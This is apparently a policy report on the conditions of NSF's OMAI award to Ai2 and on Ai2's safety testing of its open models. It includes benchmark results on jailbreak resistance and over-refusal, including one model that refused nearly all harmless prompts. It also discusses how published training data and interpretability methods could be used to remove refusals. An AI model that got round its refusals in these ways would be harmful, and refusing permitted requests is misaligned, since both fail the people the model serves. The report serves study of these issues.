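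Lambert is more specific about the dangers of relying on Chinese models, such as backdoors, insecure code and censored answers. A fully open American model is a sensible response to these dangers, because outsiders could inspect how it was made. But it would not protect against someone using the model itself to attack a network.

Near the end, Lambert proposes giving developers computing power and talent "with the directive to release the models openly". He does not suggest a test, a review or a notice to the funder before release. A funder who followed this wording would require developers to publish their models without requiring any evaluation. The directive would also leave developers less freedom than the Action Plan does, since a laboratory that found its new model dangerous could no longer choose to keep the weights private.

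There was a reasonable argument in mid-2025 for not worrying much about tests. Lambert wrote in July that the best fully open models were only then catching up with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. Anyone who wanted to misuse an open model could already download a more capable Chinese one, so another American release would add little risk.

This argument fits the July proposal better than the August manifesto. In July, Lambert asked for models with 2025's capabilities by 2027. He said he did not mean fully opening the best models of 2027, and the delay would have given people time to find out what such models could do. In August he asked for frontier open models within a year and wrote that they should be "the best models in the world". If the project succeeded, its models would be better than the open models already available, so no one could still assume that the marginal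 risk was small. The more ambitious goal therefore required more attention to testing, which the manifesto did not provide.

### Lambert's later statements on risk

Lambert has addressed the subject elsewhere. The July proposal acknowledged a need for "new systems to mitigate misuse", but he did not want companies alone to control them. He doubted that restricting AI to a select few would work, since AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. In his view, society has to design its other systems assuming that AI will be everywhere. On August 12, 2025, a week after the manifesto, he discussed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's case against open models in an interview with the NonZero Newsletter (2025).

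Lambert also sees openness as a protection. In his farewell to Ai2, he called a diverse open ecosystem crucial to reducing some of AI's risks, especially the concentration of power and a narrow approach to studying the safety of frontier models. In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture to a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) gave the need for more openness "to foster safety" as a reason for building open models. He also asked the students whether open technology platforms are controllable. These are serious arguments for publishing models, but a funder could accept all of them and still require a test before release.

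Cybersecurity concerns put more pressure on Lambert's position. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with very strong hacking abilities, and some people argued that the world would not be ready for an open equivalent. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* on Interconnects, Lambert replied that they were basing a broad policy on a collection of unknowns, and that it could leave defenders worse off. He later wrote on Interconnects that he did not expect an open-weight equivalent that year, because the Chinese laboratories he had spoken to were short of resources.

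How reassuring this is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and in cybersecurity the gap has been narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on narrow tests of skill. Even so, a funder could not count on a long warning between the first dangerous closed model and a comparable open one.

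Some people called a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026 "Black October". Lambert and Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open weights and cybersecurity, and what would change their minds (notes to Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described October's disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He was referring to AI models in general, and did not attribute the vulnerabilities to open ones. He also found some reassurance in the response, because the strain on emergency security teams looked to him like "the system working".

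## August 2025: the NSF–Nvidia award to Ai2 and its conditions

Ai2's project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Multimodal models handle images, graphs and tables as well as text. Ai2 announced the award on August 14, 2025, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described it as NSF's first major investment in AI software infrastructure for science.

Noah Smith, a research director at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, leads the project. The universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawaii at Hilo are taking part. *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research* (Potier, 2025) puts New Hampshire's share at a little over $500,000. With it, the computer scientist Samuel Carton will manage a community of scientists using the models, pass their feedback to the designers, and study how AI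 can speed up the discovery of new materials. Most of the overall funding pays for computing power.

NSF expects the first applications to include new materials and better predictions of what proteins do. Neither application is dangerous in itself, but NTIA had singled out models trained on specialized data as a possible future source of help with weapons, and OMAI's models will be trained on scientific data and literature. It therefore matters what Ai2 must check before publishing them. Ai2 told reporters to expect the first major model about 18 months into the project, or around February 2027.

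### Two linked agreements

The award consists of two cooperative agreements with the same recipient and lead researcher, both running from August 15, 2025 to July 31, 2030. Number 2413244 has an estimated total of $75 million, according to AI Analytics' *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, a copy of NSF's award data from June 2026. Number 2544856 is worth one dollar, according to AI Analytics' *Governing Cooperative Agreement*.

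NSF's rules for its major facilities explain why an agency would sign an agreement for a dollar. Under *Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026), NSF can sign one main agreement with a recipient and then attach "cooperative support agreements" for particular pieces of work. NSF treats each support agreement as a separate award, but the main agreement's terms also apply to it. A support agreement normally has its own project description, reporting duties and programmatic terms, which cover the work itself rather than the accounting.

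The two OMAI agreements appear to follow this pattern, with the one-dollar agreement governing the $75 million one. If so, either document could contain a duty to test a model before release, and a reader would have to check both to rule out such a duty. The one-dollar agreement is easy to overlook because Ai2's own acknowledgments cite only the larger award.

### The public abstract

NSF's abstract for the OMAI award, which HigherGov reproduces, describes a series of open models with good documentation and open-source interfaces. Ai2 will keep the models up to date with scientific publications, and scientists will be able to adapt them using data from their own fields. The long-term plan is to offer the infrastructure to researchers at little or no cost.

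The abstract does not mention misuse, dangerous capabilities or any review before release. The nearest phrase is "open and evolving evaluations", which is listed among the project's emphases with reproducibility, transparency, open data and scientific uses. In that context, "evaluations" most naturally means tests of how well a model performs, published so that others can repeat them. Ai2 could include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the phrase does not commit it to any or link any test result to a decision about publication.

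The abstract also presents fine-tuning as a benefit because it lets researchers improve a model and study how design choices affect training. The benefit is real, but fine-tuning also lets users remove a model's refusals, which the abstract does not discuss.

An abstract is a short public summary, so an omission from it is weak evidence about the full agreement. Here the evidence is a little stronger than usual because the text is recent. Full proposals were due by December 2023, but the abstract cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so someone wrote or revised it within about three weeks of the award. Whoever did so linked the project to current policy on open models and could also have added a sentence on safety.

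### The call for proposals

Ai2 won the award through a general competition for research infrastructure. NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (NSF 23-570, 2023) invited proposals for projects costing from $20 million to just under $100 million. Applicants could propose instruments, buildings, large datasets or software, and NSF expected to make two to five awards.

The word "risk" appears often in the call, nearly always in connection with cost and schedule. Each applicant had to submit a Project Execution Plan covering scope, budget, schedule, management, foreseeable risks and the money reserved to deal with them. For a project like OMAI, a typical risk would be a late shipment of chips. The risk that a model could help someone make a toxin would not obviously belong in the plan, though applicants could include it.

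Reviewers judged proposals on NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and on seven further ones:

- scientific need
- quality and uniqueness
- completed preparatory work
- technical readiness
- project management
- plans for operation over the project's lifetime
- training of a diverse workforce

None of these covers the harm the finished infrastructure could do. A reviewer could have raised misuse under broader impacts, which include national security, but that criterion is about benefits to society. The statement on societal risks that Congress called for in the CHIPS and Science Act would not have helped either, because NSF's deadline for introducing it fell almost eight months after full proposals were due.

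Two of the required plans could still have covered a model's release. In the operations plan, applicants had to explain how they would govern the infrastructure and give researchers access to it. Ai2 could have used this plan to propose a review before each release, or early access for a small group of testers. Applicants also had to plan and budget for "disposition", the stage when a project shuts down its infrastructure. This makes sense for a telescope or a ship, but not for a model that other people have already downloaded.

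Under an executive order on COVID-19, the call NSF posted in March 2023 required recipients to follow federal workplace safety guidance on the disease and to put the same requirement into larger subawards for services. NSF could have written a similar clause on model testing, but no comparable order required one at the time.

The call left the most important terms open. Under "Programmatic Terms and Conditions", it contains only "TBD" and a note that the program officer, the NSF official in charge of the award, will set terms suited to the project's complexity. The call therefore does not show what NSF asked of Ai2.

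An NSF award consists of the award notice with any special provisions, the budget, the proposal the notice refers to, the applicable general conditions, and any announcement the notice incorporates. Because the proposal is part of the award, a promise by Ai2 in the proposal to test its models for dangerous capabilities could have become a duty even if NSF never asked for it.

### NSF's general terms

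NSF often revises its general terms for cooperative agreements. The version issued on May 19, 2025, applied to new agreements when OMAI began. Newer versions, from June 8 and July 31, 2026, apply to an existing agreement when NSF amends it to add money.

An earlier version, NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2024), has 66 articles. Their subjects include animal welfare, human research subjects, foreign talent programs and whistleblowers, but no article title refers to AI or releasing models. The closest is Article 42, on dual-use research in the life sciences, but the federal policy behind it did not bind purely computational work. Article 37 deals with results that may be classifiable. Because titles don't show everything the articles contain, and NSF has since revised the text, this is good evidence of NSF's usual practice but weaker evidence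 about OMAI.

The 2024 terms give more detail on what an NSF official may do under a cooperative agreement. The recipient keeps full responsibility for the project, as it would under a grant. The program officer can join technical discussions, offer advice, arrange reviews, and approve technical reports where the agreement requires it. The officer may request extra work only within the project's existing scope, and may suggest only changes that don't alter the estimated cost or time.

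This significantly limits what a program officer can do. An officer who became worried about a model could ask Ai2 to run a quick test, and Ai2 might well agree. But a two-month evaluation by outside specialists would probably add cost and time, so NSF would have to formally amend the agreement. Only a Grants and Agreements Officer, a separate official, can commit NSF's money.

NSF also publishes a Research Infrastructure Guide for its facilities and mid-scale projects. The call cites the parts on execution plans, cost estimates, contingency funds and progress tracking. A section becomes binding when the award notice or NSF's supplementary terms refer to it. OMAI's award notice is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which sections bind Ai2.

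### Duties that could affect a release

Several ordinary duties could still affect when or how Ai2 publishes a model. The table draws on the 2023 call, the 2024 general terms and NSF's 2026 supplement for mid-scale projects, *Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions*. The supplement applies to an older agreement like OMAI's only if NSF adds money to it on or after July 31, 2026.

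| Duty | What it involves | How it could affect a release |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | NSF and the recipient agree on an execution plan before the award | The schedule may include release dates, so a long safety test could count as a delay |
| Annual report | The lead researcher reports results and products at least 90 days before the budget period ends | NSF could learn of a danger, perhaps after publication |
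| Reviews and site visits | NSF may require them, depending on the project | Officials would have an occasion to ask about testing |
| Cybersecurity | The recipient summarizes its security program within 90 days of the start | Good security protects weights from theft until Ai2 publishes them |
| Research security | Rules cover foreign talent programs and foreign collaborators | They affect who works on a model, and leave downloads alone |
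| Data sharing | The recipient shares findings, data and other research products | This favors publication |
| Contract approval | NSF must approve contracts above $250,000 unless the award budget already identifies them | An expensive outside safety test could need NSF's permission |

None of these duties requires evaluating a model's risks. The "risk assessment" in the cybersecurity summary covers only the project's computers and data.

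NSF was changing some of its rules around the time of the award. In November 2024 it was preparing clearer guidance on monitoring and reporting for mid-scale projects after an audit by its inspector general, according to *NSF Will Improve Mid-scale-RI Award Oversight* (Fera, 2024). It also updated its research security policies on July 10, 2025, five weeks before OMAI began. Stricter rules on public access to papers came too late to cover the original award. They apply to awards from January 22, 2026, and research from older awards will probably follow the previous policy, according to UW–Madison Libraries' *NSF Public Access Updates Now Avaialble* (2026). Those rules concern the text of papers, so they would not determine when Ai2 had to publish weights.

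The 2023 call also mentions the supplementary terms for major facilities. If the OMAI agreements incorporate them, Ai2 has one duty that looks a little like a release condition. Under the 2026 version, a recipient must consult NSF before any significant publicity about the funded work and send the agency an advance copy of each press release. NSF would then usually hear about an important model before the public did, but it would not necessarily receive any test results, and the recipient does not have to wait for approval. By contrast, the same terms require a recipient to wait for NSF's guidance, which normally takes up to 45 days, before negotiating a new collaboration with a foreign organization.

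The award's public terms include no procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to publish. If Ai2's staff discovered in January 2027 that their new model was unusually good at fixing failed virology experiments, they could publish it as planned and mention the finding in their next annual report. That report would be due in early May if the budget year ended on July 31. Keeping the weights private might involve more paperwork, because the 2024 general terms require NSF's written approval to change a project's objectives, and an open model is the central objective of this one. NSF would have every reason to agree, and Ai2 might reasonably treat a short delay as a scheduling matter that doesn't need approval.

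### The money NSF has yet to commit

NSF's strongest means of adding a condition is the part of the $75 million that it has not yet obligated, or legally committed. By June 2026 it had obligated $18,113,644, about 24% of the estimated total, which left about $56.9 million. The HigherGov record from November 2025 lists the same obligated amount to within a dollar, so NSF seems to have obligated nothing more between those dates.

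A new instalment requires an amendment to the agreement, which brings in the general terms then in force. If NSF has added money since July 31, 2026, the July 2026 terms already apply. NSF could also use an amendment to add a special condition for OMAI alone. For example, it could require Ai2 to test each major model for biological and cyber capabilities, send NSF the results, and wait 30 days before uploading the weights.

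The timing would suit such a change because, unless NSF has greatly sped up its payments, much of the money will still be unpaid when the first major model is due in early 2027. NSF can also slow payments in smaller ways. Under the call, a late annual report delays NSF's processing of the next instalment. Under the 2026 supplement, NSF can limit how much unspent money Ai2 carries into a new year and can require it to spend any excess before it receives more.

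NSF may also have some leverage through the equipment. Under the 2024 terms, a recipient normally owns what it buys with award money, but NSF can reserve the right to transfer equipment worth $5,000 or more to the government or a third party. If NSF reserved that right, it could threaten to take any such computers Ai2 bought with NSF's money, though this would be an extreme response to a dispute over testing.

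Ai2's dependence on the money is also limited. If NSF demanded a test that Ai2 thought pointless or harmful, Ai2 could turn down the remaining instalments and look for other support. NSF would then lose the project it had promoted as an answer to the Action Plan. Both sides have reason to compromise, so NSF could add a modest condition much more easily than a veto over publication.

### Nvidia's contribution and the new cluster

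Nvidia is providing its $77 million of support as technology. *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, by Wells, Nvidia's director of higher education and research, lists HGX B300 servers for training and running large models and the company's AI Enterprise software. It does not divide the total between hardware, software and other help. Cirrascale Cloud Services manages the equipment, and Supermicro supplies hardware platforms.

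Nvidia's $77 million contribution appears to be separate from NSF's award. The call for proposals banned voluntary cost sharing, in which applicants pledge their own or a partner's money toward the budget. It also limited total project costs to less than $100 million, and the two contributions total $152 million. HigherGov lists no non-federal money under the agreement. Applicants could describe outside resources in their proposals but not give dollar figures for them, so Ai2 may have described Nvidia's help without including the money in the NSF budget.

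If the support is separate, NSF's terms would not automatically apply to it, and Nvidia would have its own agreement with Ai2. Neither Nvidia nor Ai2 has announced any terms that deal with risk. Wells praises the project's openness and mentions its pledge to provide its models and software at low or zero cost. The support could come with requirements about Nvidia's software, publicity or safety tests, or with almost no requirements. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it benefits commercially when good ones are published. It therefore has little incentive to demand a delay, though it could also worry about its reputation if a model it sponsored caused harm.

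The computing cluster began operating in May 2026, nine months after the award. Ai2 explained in *Open by design* (2026) that it would publish the data, checkpoints and methods from its work as well as finished models. According to its internal research, exploratory work accounts for as much as 82% of the effort in some training projects. Closed companies usually keep such work to themselves, so other laboratories have to repeat it.

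This is a good argument for sharing research, but if Ai2 publishes checkpoints throughout a project, a test of the finished model could come too late, because an earlier checkpoint might already have most of its abilities. Any future release condition would have to cover those checkpoints too, or set a level of capability at which testing begins.

The launch announcement also shows that the project has changed since it was proposed. Ai2 is now investing in agents, models that plan, use tools and act on their own in complex environments. The public abstract does not mention agents. A model that can carry out a long series of steps on a computer raises different cyber risks from one that answers questions about scientific papers, so even a careful risk assessment from 2023 would need updating. Ai2 mentioned improving its evaluation infrastructure when discussing training and benchmarking, but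 it did not describe a safety review. It also did not give the number of chips in the cluster, which makes it hard to judge how large a model the cluster could train.

### What the signed agreements could contain

The public record, which includes the full text of the abstract and the call, contains no requirement to evaluate OMAI's models for danger and no condition on their release. Such terms could still be in the two signed agreements, Ai2's proposal or the execution plan, but none of these accompanies NSF's announcement or appears on the project page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*.

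Signed agreements can be very detailed. iDigBio, an NSF-funded project that digitizes museum specimens, posted its cooperative agreement with attachments. The agreement has a part for programmatic terms, and its financial provisions even allow a reasonable amount of coffee at meetings. An agreement that detailed could easily include a paragraph on testing models. NSF or Ai2 could also have given OMAI's scientific and technical advisory boards a role in release decisions, but the project page does not describe the boards' duties.

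NSF more likely than not left the decision about release to Ai2, without imposing a strict safety condition. NSF, Nvidia and Ai2 all publicized the project in August 2025 and contributed statements when the cluster opened in May 2026. They discussed openness, American leadership and scientific benefits at length but did not mention a safety test. NSF would probably have publicized such a test if it had negotiated one. The White House policy that NSF was helping to carry out also left decisions about release to developers. A less visible requirement, such as a promise in the proposal to evaluate misuse, remains quite possible.

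Ai2 could settle the matter by posting the agreements, as iDigBio did. Otherwise, anyone can request them from NSF under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agency may redact parts of them. The law covers federal records, so a private contract between Ai2 and Nvidia would probably be unavailable unless one of them had given NSF a copy.

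## What Ai2 has released and tested, 2023 to November 2026

NSF's public documents leave the testing of models to Ai2, so Ai2's own practice matters a great deal. In 2023, well before the award, Ai2 planned to limit what people could do with its riskier models, but it has since dropped those limits. It now trains its models to refuse harmful requests, publishes test results for some models, and lets outsiders inspect how it built them.

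### The ImpACT licences

Ai2 wrote the ImpACT licences for its datasets and models and named them after its values of impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. It would first classify each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk. The classification then determined what other people could do with it:

| Permission | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and adapt it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
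| Share an adapted version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share the original | Yes | No | No |

At every level, users had to obey a list of restrictions on use. Anyone who shared a model had to bind the next user to the same list through an enforceable agreement. Ai2 also wanted developers to fill in a short public form for each adapted version they released, explaining how they made it and what it was for. If someone broke the restrictions and did not fix the breach within 30 days, Ai2 could end the licence and publicly name them.

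A university laboratory that fine-tuned a medium-risk model could publish its own version with the restrictions attached, but anyone who wanted the original would have to get it from Ai2. If Ai2 later withdrew the original, nobody else could lawfully repost it. This would have eased the problem that publication is permanent, at least among people who respect licences.

The scheme had no category for a model too dangerous to publish. People could still download a high-risk model and use it privately, which is all an attacker would need. Ai2's overview of the licences gives no criteria for sorting models into the three classes. Still, Ai2 would have had to judge the risk of every release and show its conclusion through the licence it chose.

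Ai2 planned to use the licences first for Olmo, its family of language models, but instead released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, sell and repost a model as long as they keep certain notices. It has no risk classes and no list of forbidden uses.

Neither the ImpACT overview nor Ai2's *Research principles* gives a reason for the change. The most likely reason is that the limits hindered open science. The principles describe Ai2 as "open first" and commit it to permissive licences. Under a medium-risk licence, a researcher could not have posted a complete copy of an experiment if it included the original weights. The usual definition of open-source software also rules out restrictions on particular uses, so a model under any ImpACT licence would not have qualified as open source.

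### Rules for users and for research

Ai2 still restricts how people use the models it runs on its own computers. Ai2's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) require people who use its websites, chatbots and other services to follow its Responsible Use Guidelines. Ai2 can suspend users who break the rules, although it accepts no responsibility for monitoring them. Suspension doesn't stop people from running Olmo on their own computers under the Apache licence, because they don't need an Ai2 account to do so.

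In *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), Ai2 also announced two internal bodies to review its research, a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board. It did not say whether either could delay a model's release. If either can, Ai2 may have had its own release condition since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever applied one.

### The safety tests of Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025, three months after the NSF award. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct versions answer directly. On December 12, Ai2 added a better 32-billion-parameter Think model and the first Instruct model of that size, both called Olmo 3.1, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement.

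*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on these models, describes ten safety benchmarks. The table gives the final models' scores as percentages, averaged over three runs. Higher scores count as safer.

| Test | Design | Think 7B | Instruct 7B | Think 3.1 32B | Instruct 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful prompts | 75.4 | 94.9 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
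| DoAnythingNow | 300 harmful requests wrapped in a well-known jailbreak | 23.4 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 85.2 |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 methods of attack | 72.0 | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 2,000 disguised harmful requests | 39.0 | 69.1 | 71.7 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 250 harmless requests that resemble attacks; the model should answer | 98.8 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 98.8 |
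| WildGuard-Test | 749 adversarial prompts | 93.8 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording | 90.9 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| StrongReject | 2,294 prompts, most using one of 37 jailbreak techniques | 79.0 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| Toxigen | 1,400 requests for toxic sentences about demographic groups | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BBQ | 4,482 multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes | 89.2 | 79.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
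| WMDP | 734 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; the score is the share answered wrongly | 42.7 | 45.5 | 32.7 | 33.5 |

All of these except WMDP are content-safety evaluations. HarmBench includes requests about computer intrusion and chemical or biological harm, but a good score shows only that the model usually handles them safely.

The harmless prompts test whether a model refuses too much. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, rejected 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. The Olmo models answered at least 92% of the harmless ones.

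Their main weakness was jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The 32-billion-parameter Think model that Ai2 released in November refused only 20.2% of the DoAnythingNow prompts, and the December version refused 54.7%. Ai2 published these poor scores alongside the good ones.

Ai2 had some influence over how its models scored. The report's main safety score averages results from the six benchmarks that Ai2 followed during development, and Ai2's own classifier, WildGuard, judges the answers in all six. Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 on prompts from collections related to two of those benchmarks. It removed training examples that closely matched test questions, but the remaining examples could still have prepared the models for similar attacks.

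StrongReject, Toxigen, BBQ and WMDP are a better check, because Ai2 did not use them to guide development. Ai2 had recommended withholding benchmarks from development to other developers in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on the previous generation. The four models scored between 79% and 92% on StrongReject, which uses a different automatic judge, so their refusals work reasonably well outside Ai2's own tests.

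Later training made Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model much easier to trick into answering harmful requests, but also less likely to refuse harmless ones. Ai2 first trained the model to imitate good answers. It then used preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The model refused 83.5% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests after the first stage, 51.5% after preference training and 60.5% at the end. Over the same stages, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 86.9% to 98.8%.

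Ai2 does not seem to have set a minimum safety score for its models. It chose the final Instruct models by their average performance, the length of their answers and informal trials it called "vibe tests", and it mentions no safety minimum in describing that choice.

### Biological, chemical and cyber knowledge

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon or attack a computer. Ai2 treats wrong answers as safer. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right.

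The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model answered 66.5% correctly, up from 57.4% for Ai2's previous model of that size. Qwen 3 32B, which anyone could already download, scored 71.4% with its reasoning turned off. On this measure, someone looking for dangerous knowledge would have gained nothing from Olmo 3 that they couldn't already get from Qwen, so Olmo 3's marginal risk was probably low.

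WMDP is the only one of the ten tests that comes close to a risk evaluation, and it has serious limits:

- Ai2 reports one combined score, so a model could be weak in chemistry and strong in cybersecurity without anyone noticing.
- A refusal or a badly formatted answer counts as wrong, so the score may understate what the model knows.
- Multiple-choice questions test recall and reasoning. They do not show whether a model could guide a beginner through a failed experiment or break into a network.

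The WMDP score, which measures knowledge of dangerous subjects, is also missing from the main safety average. The newer of the two 32-billion-parameter Think models was better at refusing, with a safety average of 83.6% compared with 68.8%, but it also answered slightly more WMDP questions correctly, 67.3% compared with 65.2%.

Ai2 also ran ordinary science and programming tests. Olmo 3.1 Think answered about 57% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. Such tests measure skills that could matter for misuse, but they were not designed to measure harm.

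The safety results cover only the Think and Instruct models. Ai2 also published the Base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so someone who wanted a model without refusals could start with those. A fuller risk evaluation would therefore test the most capable version a user could obtain, including one trained to cooperate with dangerous requests.

### Molmo 2, Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro

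Ai2's later reports have less on safety. Molmo 2 is a family of small models that answer questions about images and video. The main results in *Molmo2* (2026) cover skills such as captioning, counting, pointing and following objects, as well as which answers people preferred. None of these results measures refusals or dangerous capabilities.

A video model's ability to follow a particular person through footage could be useful for surveillance, which may be a more relevant risk for such a model than weapons knowledge. On Ai2's own tracking test, which includes footage of people, Molmo2-8B scored 57.1 for locating its targets, compared with 32.2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Specialized tracking software already exists, so the added risk may be small, but the standard biological, chemical and cyber tests would not measure it.

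Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a 7-billion-parameter model with a more efficient design in *Olmo Hybrid*. It matched Olmo 3's score on a general knowledge test after 49% less training. They also made a preliminary Instruct version and compared it with Olmo 3 on 15 benchmarks of knowledge, math, coding and chat. None of the 15 tests safety, although Ai2 had reported safety scores in the equivalent results for Olmo 3 a few months earlier. The new model was trained on the same preference data as Olmo 3, so it could easily have developed the same weakness to jailbreaks.

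On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as tools for studying how language models learn, and they come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's benchmark suite covers multiple-choice questions, reading, math and coding, but not safety. This omission matters less than it does for Olmo Hybrid, because the Olmicro models are tiny by current standards and have no refusal training to test.

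Olmicro could still be useful for safety research. Ai2 used the scores of the four smaller models to predict the largest model's general score to within 0.3 points. If dangerous abilities grew as smoothly with model size, a developer could estimate them before training a large model, but some may appear more suddenly.

It is difficult to say how much NSF contributed to each release, because Ai2's acknowledgments of the award do not show how much of a model it paid for. The hardware provides some evidence. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on Nvidia H100 chips, before the NSF–Nvidia cluster opened in May 2026. Three people who worked on Olmo Hybrid are from Lambda, a cloud-computing company. Ai2 gives Olmicro's training times on Nvidia B300 servers, the type that Nvidia is supplying to the NSF project, so Olmicro may be the first of these releases to come from the new cluster.

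Olmo had federal help before that award. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* thanks NSF's NAIRR pilot and Microsoft Azure for credits to run models.

### Openness as a safety measure

Ai2 sees publication as compatible with safety. Its 2024 essay on open research argued that people cannot make a model safe without understanding what it has learned and from which data. Outsiders who study a closed model see only its answers. If they report a successful jailbreak, the company may block that one prompt without fixing the cause. With a fully open model, anyone can look for the cause and test a repair.

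In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire put this argument into practice by studying Dolci, the data Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 after the base stage. It focused on Dolci's pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training with rewards:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π\*(y | x) is the probability after ideal training. r is the reward for the answer, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. If β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely, ideal training makes an answer with one more point of reward about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

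The trouble is that a single reward can combine several qualities. If the preferred answers tend to be clearer but also more willing to help with dangerous requests, the model may learn both habits. Goodfire looked for such combinations as follows:

1. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.
2. They tested statistically which concepts were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. This gave them a list of habits the model might learn.
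3. They traced unwanted habits back to individual examples.
4. They changed the training to discourage those habits. They could remove examples, for instance, or subtract a score for the unwanted concept from the reward.

They first tested the repairs on habits they had deliberately introduced. They rewrote answers to 5% of the prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence, then trained a version of Meta's Llama on the altered data. The model picked up the trait, and most of the repairs reduced it substantially. Removing individual words or word fragments worked less well for traits that ran through a whole answer.

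Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training on the original Dolci data made a model easier to jailbreak. Ai2 said in September that the model had become more willing to help with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then tested changes meant to restore refusals while keeping the model's improvements.

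They also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A safety benchmark would miss this change because it can only measure behavior that its designers thought of in advance.

This is strong evidence for Ai2's argument. Ai2's own tests had already shown that refusals weakened during preference training, and an outside company could find out why because Ai2 had published the data and checkpoints. A closed developer could run the same analysis on its own models, but outsiders could not repeat it.

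Searching the data does not always reveal a cause. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) looked for the origin of Olmo 3's preferences for particular brands. Of 260,000 pairs of answers, only three had a preferred answer that named the brand the model had come to favor, and one had a rejected answer that did. The preference may have come from less direct associations in the data, and a dangerous habit could be just as hard to trace.

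### What inspection cannot prevent

Goodfire's paper on a fault in Olmo 3 appeared in June 2026, about seven months after Ai2 released the model. Ai2 can use the findings to improve its next model, but people who downloaded Olmo 3 can still use or misuse it.

Inspection can also help an attacker. Bhalla and colleagues say their methods can strengthen or weaken a trait. They used them to improve a model's safeguards, but someone else could try to remove safeguards in much the same way. Ai2 also labels the safety examples in its training data, so someone could repeat the later stages of training without them. Ordinary fine-tuning would usually be easier, so full openness probably adds less danger here than releasing the weights does.

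The value of openness therefore depends on how capable the model is. Researchers learned a good deal from Olmo 3, while attackers already had stronger open models. If Ai2 published a model better than any other at planning biological experiments, researchers would still benefit from the data, but the first attacker to download the weights might do serious harm before anyone had finished studying them.

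Goodfire's method let the researchers predict many changes in behavior before a full round of preference training, so some of these benefits could come before a model's release. Ai2 could publish its preference data, invite outsiders to examine it for a month, and then release the weights. This would help with refusals and unwanted habits, but it would not replace a test of dangerous capabilities, most of which a model acquires earlier in training.

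### The departures of 2026

Many of the people behind Ai2's approach left in 2026. On March 12, the institute announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was stepping down. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over temporarily. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left too. Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi and Lebrecht were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo and was a senior researcher on the NSF project, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the work on Molmo. Lambert, who led post-training, left in June.

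Money was part of the reason. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the largest companies was the best use of donations.

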